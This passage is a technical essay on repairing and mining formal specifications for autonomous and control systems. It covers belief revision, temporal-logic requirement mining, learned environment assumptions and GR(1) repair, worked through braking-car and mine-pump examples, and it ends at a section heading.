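When one repair has stronger guarantees and another has stronger assumptions, engineers can combine those guarantees with those assumptions. The combination is realisable because a controller that meets the guarantees under the weaker assumptions also meets them under the stronger ones. The same reasoning applies when neither set of assumptions implies the other, since engineers can join the two sets with "and". All candidate repairs can therefore share one set of assumptions, so engineers need to compare only the guarantees.

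When neither repair's guarantees imply the other's, choosing between them requires knowing what the symbols mean. In one case studied by Georgescu and colleagues, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and both conditions can occur at once. Giving up either rule restores realisability, but running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. The researchers therefore keep both repairs and leave the choice to a person who knows the application.

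Their third condition allows an adaptation only to keep or weaken a guarantee. This excludes the best answer for the wet road, which is to strengthen "brake within 25 m" to "brake within 36 m". The restriction matters less if the engineers write "no collision" as the guarantee and let a synthesis tool work out when to brake. They can then weaken the assumption about grip, keep the guarantee and obtain a controller that brakes earlier.

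They also need to put the speed on the correct side of the formula. If obstacles may first appear at 25 m, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² must drive at 12.3 m/s or less. A synthesis tool can find this limit if the controller chooses the speed. But if the specification lists "the car travels at 15 m/s" as an assumption, "no collision" is unrealisable, and the adaptation procedure will have to weaken that requirement.

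### How far to weaken an assumption

The preference for stronger assumptions contradicts most earlier advice. Chatterjee and colleagues and Seshia and colleagues all want assumptions to be as weak as possible. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) explains that a controller built on weaker assumptions works in more environments. Among repairs with the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one that is easiest to satisfy, which, by the reversal described above, is the one with the strongest assumptions.

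They defend this by citing the risk of overgeneralising from one surprise. For example, suppose a car manages only 4 m/s² on a cold, rainy night. Engineers could assume that grip this poor can occur only in cold rain, in any rain, or in any cold weather. The last two assumptions are both weaker than the first, and neither implies the other. Suppose the fleet can keep its timetable if it slows down in all rain or in all cold weather, but not if it does both.

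If the engineers allow for poor grip in all cold weather, they may next find poor grip on a warm, rainy day. They then have to allow for it in rain as well, which makes the timetable impossible to keep. If they had first allowed for poor grip only in cold rain, they could extend the assumption to all rain and still keep the timetable. Narrowing the assumption after the warm, rainy day would also help, but Georgescu and colleagues argue that this may take more data than a deployed system provides.

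The example shows that a broad assumption can, but need not, lead to the loss of a guarantee later. The second weakening need not admit everything the rejected alternative admits, although Georgescu and colleagues write that it must. The engineers might only need to admit poor grip in cold weather and in heavy warm rain, so the car could still drive normally in drizzle.

The argument also covers only lost guarantees, not collisions. On the warm, rainy day, a car whose specification allows for poor grip only in cold rain still brakes at 25 m and hits whatever is in front of it. A specification that allowed for poor grip in all rain would have prevented this. Where an unexpected condition can injure someone, that is a strong reason to choose the weaker assumption and accept some unnecessary slow driving.

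### The argument for minimal change

The preferences for stronger guarantees and for stronger assumptions both follow from the idea that a revision should change as little as possible. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this idea since the 1980s as belief revision. The dominant theory is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It came partly from work on changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Laws, like guarantees, state what ought to happen. However, researchers who apply the model to laws have had to modify it extensively, for instance by adding a representation of time to handle retroactive changes.

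Applied to specifications, the argument has five premises:

1. The engineers had a reason for every statement in the specification.
2. The new evidence contradicts some statements and has no bearing on the rest.
3. Nobody should give up a statement without a reason.
4. It is possible to rank revisions by how much they give up.
5. The revision that gives up least is also the safest.

If all five hold, the engineers should choose the revision that gives up least.

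Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a controller realisable, without checking whether those assumptions describe the real environment. Such an assumption has no evidence behind it, so there is little reason to preserve it.

A stop that ends too close to an obstacle shows that at least one of the statements about the road, the reaction time, the speed and the detector is false, but not which one. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature is usually more entrenched than a single fact, so the engineers keep the formula v²/2a and can question the value 7 m/s². This agrees with van Lamsweerde's distinction between natural laws and hypotheses. Entrenchment does not easily settle whether to revise the 7 m/s² or the 0.5 s reaction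 time, so the engineers need measurements to decide.

**What may they give up?** The AGM model sets out rules, called postulates, for giving up a statement *p*. The main ones are:

- *Success*: *p* no longer follows from what remains (unless it is a logical truth).
- *Inclusion*: the change adds nothing new.
- *Vacuity*: if *p* did not follow from the original beliefs, nothing changes.
- *Recovery*: putting *p* back restores everything that was lost.

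Recovery can be dangerous for a specification, although it is meant to prevent unnecessary losses. Suppose a report of ice makes the engineers give up "the road allows at least 4 m/s²". They must also give up "at least 7 m/s²", because it implies the first statement. If a test then shows that the road does allow at least 4, Recovery requires them to restore "at least 7" as well, although the test provided no evidence for it. The encyclopedia has a similar example, in which someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. If they then learn that he is a shoplifter, Recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

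The AGM postulates for revision do not by themselves force a revision to be small. One operation that satisfies them keeps only the new statement and its consequences whenever that statement contradicts the old beliefs. The result is as uninformative as the specification that says only "true". Theorists have therefore proposed additional postulates that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

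Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constructive Preference Relations*, describe giving up an LTL formula as admitting selected traces that violate it. A preference order on traces ranks the violations by plausibility, and only the most plausible are admitted. This works only if there is always a most plausible violation to admit. The researchers prove that no algorithm can decide, for every order in the form they study, whether the order guarantees one. They then construct families of orders that do, so engineers can still use the method, but someone has to choose the order.

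The size of a change also depends on which statements the engineers treat as basic. Suppose their specification is a plain list that includes "at least 7 m/s²" and "brake within 25 m", and they used the 7 m/s² to calculate the 25 m. The smallest edit replaces the 7 with a 4 and leaves the braking rule alone, so the car will hit obstacles on wet roads. If the engineers had recorded that the rule depends on the 7 m/s² assumption, dropping the assumption would also remove the justification for the rule, and they would have to calculate a new threshold.

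Belief revision theorists make the same distinction with *belief bases*, which contain only the beliefs that people hold independently. A derived belief disappears when it loses its support. *Adapting Requirements Models to Varying Environments* (Alrajeh, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde) applies a similar idea to requirements. Its models record how each requirement depends on conditions in the environment. When those conditions change, an automated procedure computes new requirements that still meet one or more fixed goals, preferring the least costly adaptation. Here "no collision" would be a fixed goal, and the braking threshold could be raised or lowered.

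### A mistaken belief or a changed world

The AGM postulates were designed for learning more about a world that stays the same. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the postulates need drastic modification when the world itself has changed. They use *revision* for learning more about an unchanged world and *update* for taking account of a change in it.

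Suppose engineers know that on Monday either the street was wet or the car's tyres were worn, but not both. They then receive one of two messages:

- "The tyres were worn on Monday." This corrects their knowledge of Monday, and they can conclude that the street was dry.
- "The tyres have become worn since Monday." This reports a change, and they cannot conclude anything about the street. It may be wet now, in which case the car has both problems.

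Creignou, Ktari and Papini explain the difference between revision and update in terms of possible situations in *Belief Erasure in Propositional Logic*. Before the message that the tyres are worn, the possible situations are a wet street with good tyres and a dry street with worn tyres. Revision selects the situations with worn tyres that are closest to this pair as a whole. Only the second remains, because it already has worn tyres. Update changes each situation separately and as little as possible, so the first becomes a wet street with worn tyres and the second stays the same.

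Using revision where update is appropriate can be dangerous for a deployed car. In this example, engineers using revision would rule out the combination of a wet street and worn tyres, which has the longest stopping distance. Each method makes a minimal change by its own standard, but only update keeps this worst case as a possibility.

The distinction also affects how earlier approvals should be judged. An approval that overlooked the steep street was mistaken from the start, but one given before the November leaves may have been correct at the time.

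Engineers can distinguish the two cases by dating their assumptions. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) points out that revision remains usable in a changing world if the propositions have fixed dates. For example, "the road allowed at least 7 m/s² in July" can stay in the records when "the road allows at least 7 m/s² in November" turns out to be false.

Dates do not settle every case. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* argues that it is not always possible to distinguish update from revision. In its example of a bird with a broken wing, either the wing broke recently or the reasoner was wrong to believe that it was intact. Engineers with no braking data from before November face the same difficulty. They would be prudent to check the old approvals as well as allow for further change.

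### Where the smallest change is not the safest

The last premise of the argument, that the revision which gives up least is the safest, fails in some simple cases. On the wet road, the assume–guarantee formula stays true when its assumption fails, so the smallest change is no change. Anyone who wants only to preserve the whole formula has no reason to revise it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that a system built from such a formula gives no guarantees on traces that violate the assumptions. The engineers have a reason to revise the formula only because they also believe the assumption about the road and need it to be true.

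*CTL Model Update for System Modifications* (2011) describes a similar problem in correcting a model of a system so that it satisfies a formula in CTL, another temporal logic. It begins with a principle of minimal change, but even a small edit, such as deleting one transition, can remove much of what a system can do. After case studies of a microwave oven and a file system, the paper adds the condition that as many states as possible should remain reachable, which significantly improves the results in complex cases.

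Minimal change can also fit a specification too closely to the evidence. Suppose the fleet has logged 99 stops on wet leaves, and the lowest deceleration was 6.5 m/s². "At least 6.5 m/s²" is the strongest assumption of this form that is consistent with all of them. Under this assumption, the car can keep its 25 m rule because it would stop 0.2 m short of the obstacle. If the "no collision" guarantee stays the same, Georgescu and colleagues' rules favour this assumption over "at least 4 m/s²".

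But 6.5 m/s² is only the lowest value so far. If conditions stay the same, each of the next 100 stops is as likely to have the lowest value of all 199 as each of the 99 in the log. The chance that at least one of them falls below 6.5 m/s² is therefore 100/199, or about 50%. The car hits the obstacle if its deceleration is below about 6.4 m/s². If the engineers instead choose "at least 4 m/s²", based on tests of wet roads, they change the assumption more and have to raise the braking threshold by 11 m. The car will then often brake earlier than it needs to, but it can lose far more grip before it hits the obstacle.

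## Learning new requirements from recorded behaviour

Specification mining means inferring formal properties from recorded or simulated behaviour. Engineers do it by hand when they take the lowest of 99 logged decelerations and write "at least 6.5 m/s²". It is attractive after drift because a fleet in new conditions produces new traces every day, but engineers may not have time to write new formulas. It also helps when the original requirements were never written as precise formulas. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, report that the requirements they encountered in the car industry included "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence".

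Researchers in this field often call a mined formula a "requirement", although it may be something that nobody ever required.

### Fitting a template to traces

Jin and colleagues start from a template, an STL formula with some of its numbers missing, which an engineer supplies. For the example car, it could be "always, if an obstacle is within 25 m, the brakes are on within τ seconds", where τ is unknown. The method then repeats three steps:

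1. Find the tightest value of τ that all the traces satisfy.
2. Search a simulation of the system for a run that violates the resulting formula.
3. If the search finds one, add its trace to the others and go back to step 1. If not, stop.

For the car, this might go as follows:

| Round | Longest delay in the traces | Candidate formula | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 s | brakes on within 0.36 s | a run with a delay of 0.40 s |
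| 2 | 0.40 s | brakes on within 0.40 s | a run with a delay of 0.42 s |
| 3 | 0.42 s | brakes on within 0.42 s | no violating run |

The value has to be tight, because "within 10 s" is also true of every trace but is useless. The method therefore can't look for the value with the highest robustness, which would be the loosest one available. Jin and colleagues want to know that a car can reach 100 mph but not 101, rather than just that it stays below 200. They look for values at which the formula holds but a small change would make it false. Robustness at these values is usually close to zero.

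Trying every combination of values quickly becomes too slow, because three unknown numbers with 100 possible values each give a million combinations. But many templates are monotonic, meaning that changing a number in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. If the brakes are always on within 0.42 s, they are also always on within 0.5 s. For these templates, a binary search needs about seven checks per number, or about 21 in total. No algorithm can decide for every template whether it is monotonic, but an automated solver took about a tenth of a second to decide this for each of the four sample templates that Jin and colleagues list.

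A template with several unknowns can have several tightest answers. Suppose a car accelerates from rest at a steady 3 m/s². "For the first 5 s, the speed is at most 15 m/s" and "for the first 10 s, the speed is at most 30 m/s" are both as tight as possible. Jin and colleagues' tool returns one answer, which depends on the number the user chose to tighten first. In *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015) instead map the boundary between the values that fail and the rest. An engineer can then see, for example, how much the limit on engine speed has to change if the limit on vehicle speed goes up.

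### Searching for a violating run

A program called a falsifier does the search in step 2. It simulates the system with some input, such as a pattern of throttle positions, and calculates the robustness value of the resulting trace. It then adjusts the input to lower this value, and a negative value means the trace is a counterexample. Jin and colleagues' falsifier does this from many random starting points. In their running example, an automatic transmission should keep the engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the car below 120 mph, and a simulated run breaks both limits.

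The falsifier's failure to find a violation doesn't prove the formula, because no algorithm for systems of this kind can always find a violation when one exists. Jin and colleagues argue that a formula that survives extensive simulation is probably close to the truth. Hoxha and colleagues promise only that the values they report as failing really do fail.

Most of the computing time goes into simulation, so later work has tried to choose the runs better. In *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Sabato and Kong (2018) fit a statistical model to the runs so far, then use it to predict the robustness of each untried run and the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm picks runs that look likely to violate the formula or whose outcome is very uncertain. It gives uncertainty more weight where a violation already looks likely, so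 it wastes fewer runs on regions that are merely unexplored. On a mathematical test function and a model of an automatic transmission, the algorithm did 30% to 40% better on average than other search methods.

A better search doesn't help if the simulation is out of date. Suppose a heat wave makes the example car's computer slow down to avoid overheating, and the simulation doesn't model temperature. The falsifier will never find a delay above 0.42 s, so the engineers have to add traces from the real cars.

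### Good traces and bad traces

The loop above treats every trace as an example of what the formula should allow. Such examples alone do not determine how far the formula should extend beyond them. A mining tool could return "true", which all traces satisfy, or, at the other extreme, a list of exactly the traces it was given. The rule "choose the tightest value" settles the matter, but it is a convention and does not follow from the traces.

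Bad traces rule out formulas that are too permissive. Suppose the company tests the car on a dry track with a foam obstacle. The car stops in time in every test with a delay of up to 0.57 s and hits the foam in every test with a delay of 0.62 s or more. Any limit on the delay from 0.57 s up to, but not including, 0.62 s separates the two groups, and a cautious engineer would choose 0.57 s.

With labels, a tool can also learn the form of the formula and not only its numbers. Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, score each candidate by how well it separates regular traces from anomalous ones:

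score = (mean robustness of regular traces − mean robustness of anomalous traces) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

If a formula has a mean robustness of 1.2 m on the regular stops and −0.8 m on the anomalous ones, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6 m, it scores 2.0/1.0 = 2. To search through formulas of different forms, Saveri and Bortolussi represent each one as a point in space, so that formulas with similar robustness values on typical traces lie close together. An optimiser picks out a promising point, and the tool looks up the nearest formula in a database of millions. In a test of the lookup with 1,000 queries, the median similarity between the target formula and the best match was 0.90 for formulas with up to five components and 0.85 for those with 16 to 20.

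Labels are especially informative about timing. Stops with delays of 0.42 s and 0.81 s contain the same events in the same order, so an LTL formula over these events cannot separate them. When one such trace is labelled good and the other bad, *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) encodes the decisive differences in delay as extra propositions. An ordinary LTL mining tool can then find a formula that separates the traces. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) similarly prepares traces whose variables can have any data type, so that standard mining algorithms can use them.

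### Mining assumptions about the environment

In assumption mining, the labels come from a guarantee that people have already fixed. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, feed random inputs into a model of the system and label each one good if the output satisfies the guarantee and bad if it doesn't. Their algorithm then tries STL templates, starting with the shortest, until one separates good inputs from bad ones accurately enough. A falsifier looks for an input that satisfies this candidate assumption but leads to a bad output. If it finds one, the algorithm adds this input to the bad ones and continues.

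For example, if a component delays its input by one second and its output must be positive from second 1 to second 100, a valid assumption is that its input is positive from second 0 to second 99.

When the random inputs contain no bad cases, Mohammadinejad and colleagues fit the tightest formula to the good inputs, but they warn that it may not generalise beyond them.

An assumption mined in this way is a condition under which the system works. Whether the real environment meets it is a separate question, and it takes real data to answer. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, combine the two. They explain the idea with two cars that approach a crossing at right angles, both at distance *d*. One of them drives at a constant speed *v* and needs to clear a crossing of width *w* before the other arrives. Nobody has to model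 the other driver in detail. It is enough to know that the other car's speed stays below *vd*/(*d* + *w*). At 10 m/s, with *d* = 40 m and *w* = 10 m, this is 8 m/s. (The formula in the paper has the two speeds the wrong way round.)

In the main experiment, an autonomous car must change lanes in front of a human-driven car without colliding, leaving the two lanes or exceeding a set time. The falsifier controls the human-driven car. At first it may use any physically possible acceleration, and it easily blocks the lane change by speeding up. These runs become the bad examples. The good examples are snapshots of real driving from a database that covers more than 50 million miles. A classifier then learns an upper limit on the human-driven car's acceleration, which depends on the positions and speeds of the cars. The limit must admit every good example and exclude as many bad ones as possible.

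After four rounds, the falsifier could no longer find a violation. The procedure took about 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues then removed the collision-avoidance rule from the car's controller, and the falsifier found a collision. This is a useful check because an assumption that is too strong can make a broken controller look safe.

They also calculate how much real behaviour the learned limit could wrongly exclude. In the simplest version, with *N* good examples and a classifier that uses *p* features, the probability of excluding more than a share ε is at most

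Σ C(*N*, *j*) ε^*j* (1 − ε)^(*N* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *p* + 2.

This is the chance of getting at most *p* + 2 heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With 1,000 examples, five features and ε = 2%, this chance is less than 0.1%.

The calculation requires independent examples from one fixed distribution, so it no longer holds if drivers start to behave differently. The bad examples are behaviours that would make the controller fail, and the classifier excludes them if they are absent from the data, even though drivers may sometimes behave that way. The 2% it may wrongly exclude is therefore likely to contain the behaviour that matters most. For example, if one driver in a hundred speeds up to close the gap but the sample includes no such drivers, the mined assumption can rule out that behaviour.

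Both methods need a finished controller to test. If engineers have only a specification, tools can learn assumptions from counterstrategies, which are ways for the environment to force a failure.

### Mining rules for neural networks

Requirements are harder to mine from a neural network because the inputs that should receive the same output rarely form a simple shape. Researchers have tried to derive rules for networks from their neurons, older algorithms for the same job, and labelled data.

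In many networks, each neuron outputs either zero (off) or a positive number (on). An activation pattern fixes some neurons as on and others as off, and leaves the rest open. The specification is "every input that produces this pattern gets this label". In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for patterns that fix as few neurons as possible. Their basic method starts with a detailed pattern and tries opening one neuron at a time. The neuron stays open if a verification tool can still prove the property.

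They illustrate this with a collision-avoidance network for drones, which gives one of five instructions. In one head-on encounter, proofs of local robustness around three examples covered 4.2% of the region of inputs that belong to the instruction "weak left". A pattern learned from the same three examples covered 10.6%. Learning the pattern from the entire region raised coverage to 26.4%, and removing unnecessary neurons from the pattern raised it to 32.4%.

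Their larger coverage makes these proofs much more useful than proofs of local robustness, but they too show only that the network's outputs are consistent, not that they are correct. Retraining can also change what each neuron responds to, so engineers would have to mine the patterns again after every update.

Many neural networks in computer systems replace hand-written algorithms that people used for years. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses these older algorithms as references. Its tool, SpecTRA, divides the possible inputs into small regions and keeps those where there is at least one possible output that no reference algorithm gives. It then merges neighbouring regions into rules that allow any output a reference algorithm gave there.

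Chaudhary and colleagues tried SpecTRA on Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of the next piece of a streamed video. SpecTRA derived 30 rules from two older algorithms. One rule allows only the two lowest of six quality levels when the viewer has just 4 to 5 seconds of video buffered and recent downloads were slow. The researchers then ran a verification tool on three versions of Pensieve. The smallest version provably satisfied 5 rules and violated 20, while the largest satisfied 1 and violated 28. The tool ran out of time on the remaining cases.

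On recorded test data, the three versions obeyed the rules in 97% to 99% of the cases where a rule applied. The verifier's results look worse because it searches for any input that breaks a rule, including inputs that may never occur in practice. A violation also isn't always a mistake, because people replaced the old algorithms to get better results. One of the two references broke the rules in 13% of the cases the rules covered. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe the rules as "guidance rather than strict requirements".

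Some violations do look like faults. One version of Pensieve chose the highest quality when only one chunk of video was buffered and the last download had been slow, which could interrupt playback. The simpler of the two older algorithms would have chosen the lowest quality.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) learns rules from data labelled with correct answers instead of from old algorithms. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs until the cases in each group have similar answers. Each group becomes a rule of the form "if the inputs are in these ranges, the output must be in this range".

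People have written rules for predicting the speed of a wireless connection from its last four values, such as that a steady rise should continue. On about 792,000 test cases, these human rules covered 41% of cases and were right in 90% of those. AutoSpec's rules covered almost every case but were right in only 72%. Dividing the inputs into a uniform grid worked slightly better, at 78%, but this method becomes far too slow with many inputs.

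AutoSpec also certifies a lower bound on each rule's accuracy. With probability 1 − δ, a rule's true accuracy is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2*N*)) below its accuracy on *N* samples. With 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.55 percentage points, so AutoSpec certifies a rule with a measured accuracy of 97% as at least 96.45% accurate.

The certificate is weaker than it looks because it defines accuracy as the share of all samples that don't violate the rule, and a sample to which the rule doesn't apply cannot violate it. A rule that applies to 1% of the samples and is wrong every time therefore has an accuracy of 99%. This helps explain why, on a radio task with 4,096 inputs, every rule met its certified accuracy on new data but the rules gave the right answer in only 43% of the cases. The calculation also assumes that the rule was chosen before anyone looked at the samples, whereas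 AutoSpec measures accuracy on the same data it used to build the rules. Jin, Liao and colleagues warn that the rules and their certificates may become invalid if real inputs differ from the training data, as they do under drift.

### A braking delay that nearly doubles

When a run violates the candidate formula, the template-based loop changes the formula rather than the system. This is right for describing how the system behaves, but it is a serious flaw if the aim is to decide what the system ought to do.

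On a dry road in spring, the example car's longest delay before the brakes come on is 0.42 s, and the mined formula is "brakes on within 0.42 s". The car covers 6.3 m during the delay and 16.1 m while braking, so it stops in 22.4 m. It starts to react at 25 m, which leaves a margin of 2.6 m.

During the heat wave, the computers slow down and the longest delay rises to 0.81 s. The engineers run the mining tool on the new traces, and it returns "brakes on within 0.81 s", which all the traces satisfy. But the car now covers 15 × 0.81 = 12.2 m before the brakes come on and needs 28.2 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 25 m away at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). If the company replaces the old limit of 0.5 s with the mined limit, the braking delay passes every check, but the 25 m rule no longer prevents collisions.

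The tool correctly found the tightest limit that the traces satisfy, and a better falsifier could only have raised it further.

Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues raise this objection in their slides *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, with the question "Aren't you supposed to check if design satisfies requirements". They point out that engineers don't always write the requirements before the design, and still have to identify what performance a controller should achieve. This is a good answer for properties on which nobody has a firm view yet, such as how quickly an engine should settle after a gear change. It doesn't work for the braking delay, which already had a limit that was set for a reason.

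Hoxha and colleagues go further, writing that when a system fails its specification and engineers cannot change the design, "the guarantees provided should be updated". This is honest in a data sheet, since customers should know if the engine can reach 4,800 revolutions per minute. But an updated data sheet doesn't make the system acceptable. A company that discovers a braking delay of 0.81 s should stop promising 0.5 s and also stop driving at 15 m/s with a 25 m threshold.

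### Replies to the objection

One reply is to mine assumptions but not guarantees. Suppose the engineers keep "no collision" as the guarantee and enter 0.81 s as an assumption about the delay. The car then has to start braking at more than 28.2 m, or at 29.6 m with the original margin of 1.4 m. If the detector's range is too short for that, the car has to drive at 13.8 m/s or less. Entering 0.81 s as a guarantee weakened the specification, but entering it as an assumption makes the specification stricter, because a weaker assumption requires the system to meet its guarantee under more conditions.

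This reply is strong, but it depends on where people draw the line between the system and its environment. Whoever writes the braking rule assumes a limit on the computer's delay, while the team that builds the computer treats that limit as a guarantee, which it could keep by installing a bigger fan. If the company treats every mined limit as an assumption, its cars will be safe but slower than they need to be, and nobody will be responsible for installing the fan. If the computer team mines its own guarantee from recorded behaviour, the original problem returns.

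Labelled failures also stop the limit from rising. In the track tests, every run with a delay of 0.62 s or more hit the foam, so runs with a delay of 0.81 s count as bad examples. The mined limit stays below 0.62 s however many of these runs the heat wave produces. This works only if the labels come from the requirement. If someone labels traces as "regular" because they look like most other traces, slow stops will be labelled regular once they are common.

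The company also needs enough failures to learn from, and if its fleet rarely hits anything, it has to produce them in simulations or on a test track. The labels can also go out of date. When wet leaves limit braking to 6.5 m/s², the car can stop in time only if the delay is no more than 0.51 s. A stop with a delay of 0.55 s, labelled as a good example in the dry data, would then end in a collision, so the engineers have to relabel the traces or include the road surface in the formula.

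Finally, engineers can treat a mined formula as a proposal. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* calls formulas extracted from simulations "de facto" specifications, which an engineer then refines into formal requirements. The result then depends on the engineer, who needs an independent standard for rejecting proposals. For the braking delay, that standard is "no collision", which allows a delay of just under 0.6 s at 15 m/s on a dry road.

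Mining can even reveal faults when used this way. Jin and colleagues suggest mining a formula such as "the signal settles within τ seconds" to discover oscillations that nobody thought to test for. They also used mining to find a bug in a prototype diesel engine controller, and one of the controller's designers confirmed the bug. The jump from 0.42 to 0.81 s is a similar clue, which leads the engineers to the overheating computer, but they will see the jump only if they have kept the formula from the spring.

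## Repairing a specification from counterexamples

Engineers who already have a specification can start from a failure and change only the formulas that cause it. If a synthesis tool finds before deployment that no controller can satisfy the guarantees, engineers can add assumptions. They have to weaken an assumption if a trace shows after deployment that it is false.

Tools can make both repairs automatically and check that the result is realisable, but not that the new assumptions are true.

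### The GR(1) game

Most of these tools work on GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". This restricted form of LTL has three kinds of statement:

- *initial conditions*, such as "the pump is off at the start";
- *step rules*, which apply at every step and may also refer to the next one, such as "always (methane → next not pump)";
- *recurring goals* of the form "always eventually p", which means that p becomes true again and again for ever.

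The environment and the system each have their own. If θ stands for the initial conditions, ρ for the step rules and J for a recurring goal, the whole specification is

(θ_env ∧ always ρ_env ∧ always eventually J_env) → (θ_sys ∧ always ρ_sys ∧ always eventually J_sys),

with as many recurring goals on each side as the engineers need.

A standard test case is the mine pump. The environment controls "high water" and "methane", and the system controls "pump".

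| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Assumption 1: two steps of pumping bring the water down | always (pump in this step and the last → next not high water) |
| Assumption 2: high water and methane never occur together | always not (high water and methane) |
| Guarantee 1: after high water, the pump is on | always (high water → next pump) |
| Guarantee 2: after methane, the pump is off | always (methane → next not pump) |

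A synthesis tool treats such a specification as a game. At each step the environment chooses its values and the system responds. The system loses if it has to break one of its step rules, or if the environment meets all its recurring goals and the system does not meet all its own. The environment loses if it breaks one of its own step rules.

The tool calculates the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can always win. If the game starts inside this region, the specification is realisable and the winning moves make up a controller. For the mine pump, the strategy "on after high water, otherwise off" wins because assumption 2 rules out the only situation where the two guarantees conflict.

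If the game starts outside the winning region, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way to satisfy every assumption and still force a guarantee to fail. In the braking example, if no assumption limits where obstacles appear, putting a crate on the road 10 m ahead is a counterstrategy.

### Adding assumptions before deployment

In 2013, Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, presented an algorithm that reads missing assumptions off the counterstrategy. One of their examples is a variant of the request-and-cancel system. The environment controls the signals "request" and "clear", and the system controls "grant" and "valid". The system must:

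- eventually grant every request;
- never grant in the step after a clear or another grant;
- keep "valid" off while "clear" is on;
- issue a valid grant again and again.

The environment can win by keeping "request" and "clear" on forever, which forces "valid" to stay off. The algorithm represents this counterstrategy as a graph and looks for statements that are true on every path through it, such as "eventually, request stays on forever". The counterstrategy violates the negation of this statement, "request goes off again and again", so adding the negation to the specification as an assumption rules the counterstrategy out.

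The environment still wins by switching "request" on and off while "clear" stays on, so the algorithm analyses the new counterstrategy and adds another assumption. It continues until it reaches a depth set by the user or the specification becomes realisable. It discards any set of assumptions that is equivalent to "false".

Alur and colleagues list three of the resulting repairs, all of which make the specification realisable. Two of them force "clear" to stay off permanently, at least from the second step on, which the researchers warn may not be what the designer intended. The third assumes that "request" is repeatedly off, and that whenever it is off, "clear" is off in the same step and the next. This repeatedly gives the system two consecutive steps without a clear, so it can withhold a grant in the first and issue a valid one in the second.

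In a second example, a lift serves three floors and may move up only when someone has pressed a button. A designer adds the guarantee that the lift visits every floor again and again, which fails if no one ever presses a button. The algorithm generates two alternative assumptions: that someone presses a button again and again, or that every step without a button press is followed by a step with one. Alur and colleagues consider the first more reasonable. But nobody needs a lift to visit floors where no one is waiting, so the designer could instead withdraw the new guarantee. The algorithm can't generate this option because it only adds assumptions.

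The best evidence for the method comes from a specification for an on-chip bus, a connection that several devices share. Alur and colleagues deleted the assumption that the receiving device is ready infinitely often, and the algorithm recovered it from the first counterstrategy. The algorithm also suggested assuming that one of the devices never requests the bus after the first step. Either assumption makes the specification realisable, but only someone who knows the bus can see that the second is absurd.

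Davide Cavezza and Dalal Alrajeh later developed a related method that searches for minimal additions. Georgescu and colleagues warn that such methods can overfit the assumptions to the current guarantees. Assumption 2 of the mine pump specification has a similar weakness, because it was included for simplicity and no fact about mines guarantees it.

### Weakening assumptions after a violation

Suppose the pump's sensors now report methane and high water in the same step. Titus Buckworth and colleagues published a repair algorithm for this situation in 2023. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues describe how the algorithm works and build it into a shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

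The algorithm combines two programs. One uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples, to propose weaker formulas. The other is a synthesis tool that checks them. On the mine pump, they proceed as follows:

1. The trace shows high water and methane together, which contradicts assumption 2.
2. The learner weakens assumption 2 until it admits the trace. The simplest way is to delete it.
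3. The synthesis tool checks whether the system can still keep both guarantees. It can't, and the tool returns a counterstrategy: the environment produces high water and methane together, and in the next step the pump has to be both on and off.
4. The learner weakens a guarantee so that this counterstrategy no longer forces a failure. Guarantee 1 becomes "always (high water and no methane → next pump)".
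5. The synthesis tool finds the new specification realisable and constructs a controller, which keeps the pump off after methane however high the water is.

In larger specifications, steps 3 and 4 may have to run several times.

Step 4 could equally have weakened guarantee 2 and let the pump run in methane, since the formulas don't represent the risk of an explosion. The paper proves that every repair meets the four conditions for an adaptation, so those conditions don't rule this one out.

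The repaired specification lets the mine flood for as long as the methane lasts, so the researchers also tried a version that requires high water always to clear eventually. This version was unrealisable because the methane might never go away. They made it realisable by assuming that, again and again, there is no methane for two steps in a row. The pump needs two steps because assumption 1 guarantees lower water only after two steps of pumping.

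The repair has therefore weakened one assumption and added another. The new assumption holds in the researchers' simulated mine, where methane has a one-in-four chance of clearing at each step and only about one episode in 300 lasts more than 20 steps. In a real mine, whether it holds would depend on the ventilation. No finite trace can refute the assumption, so the monitor can only warn that the methane has lasted unusually long.

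### Repairing a shield during operation

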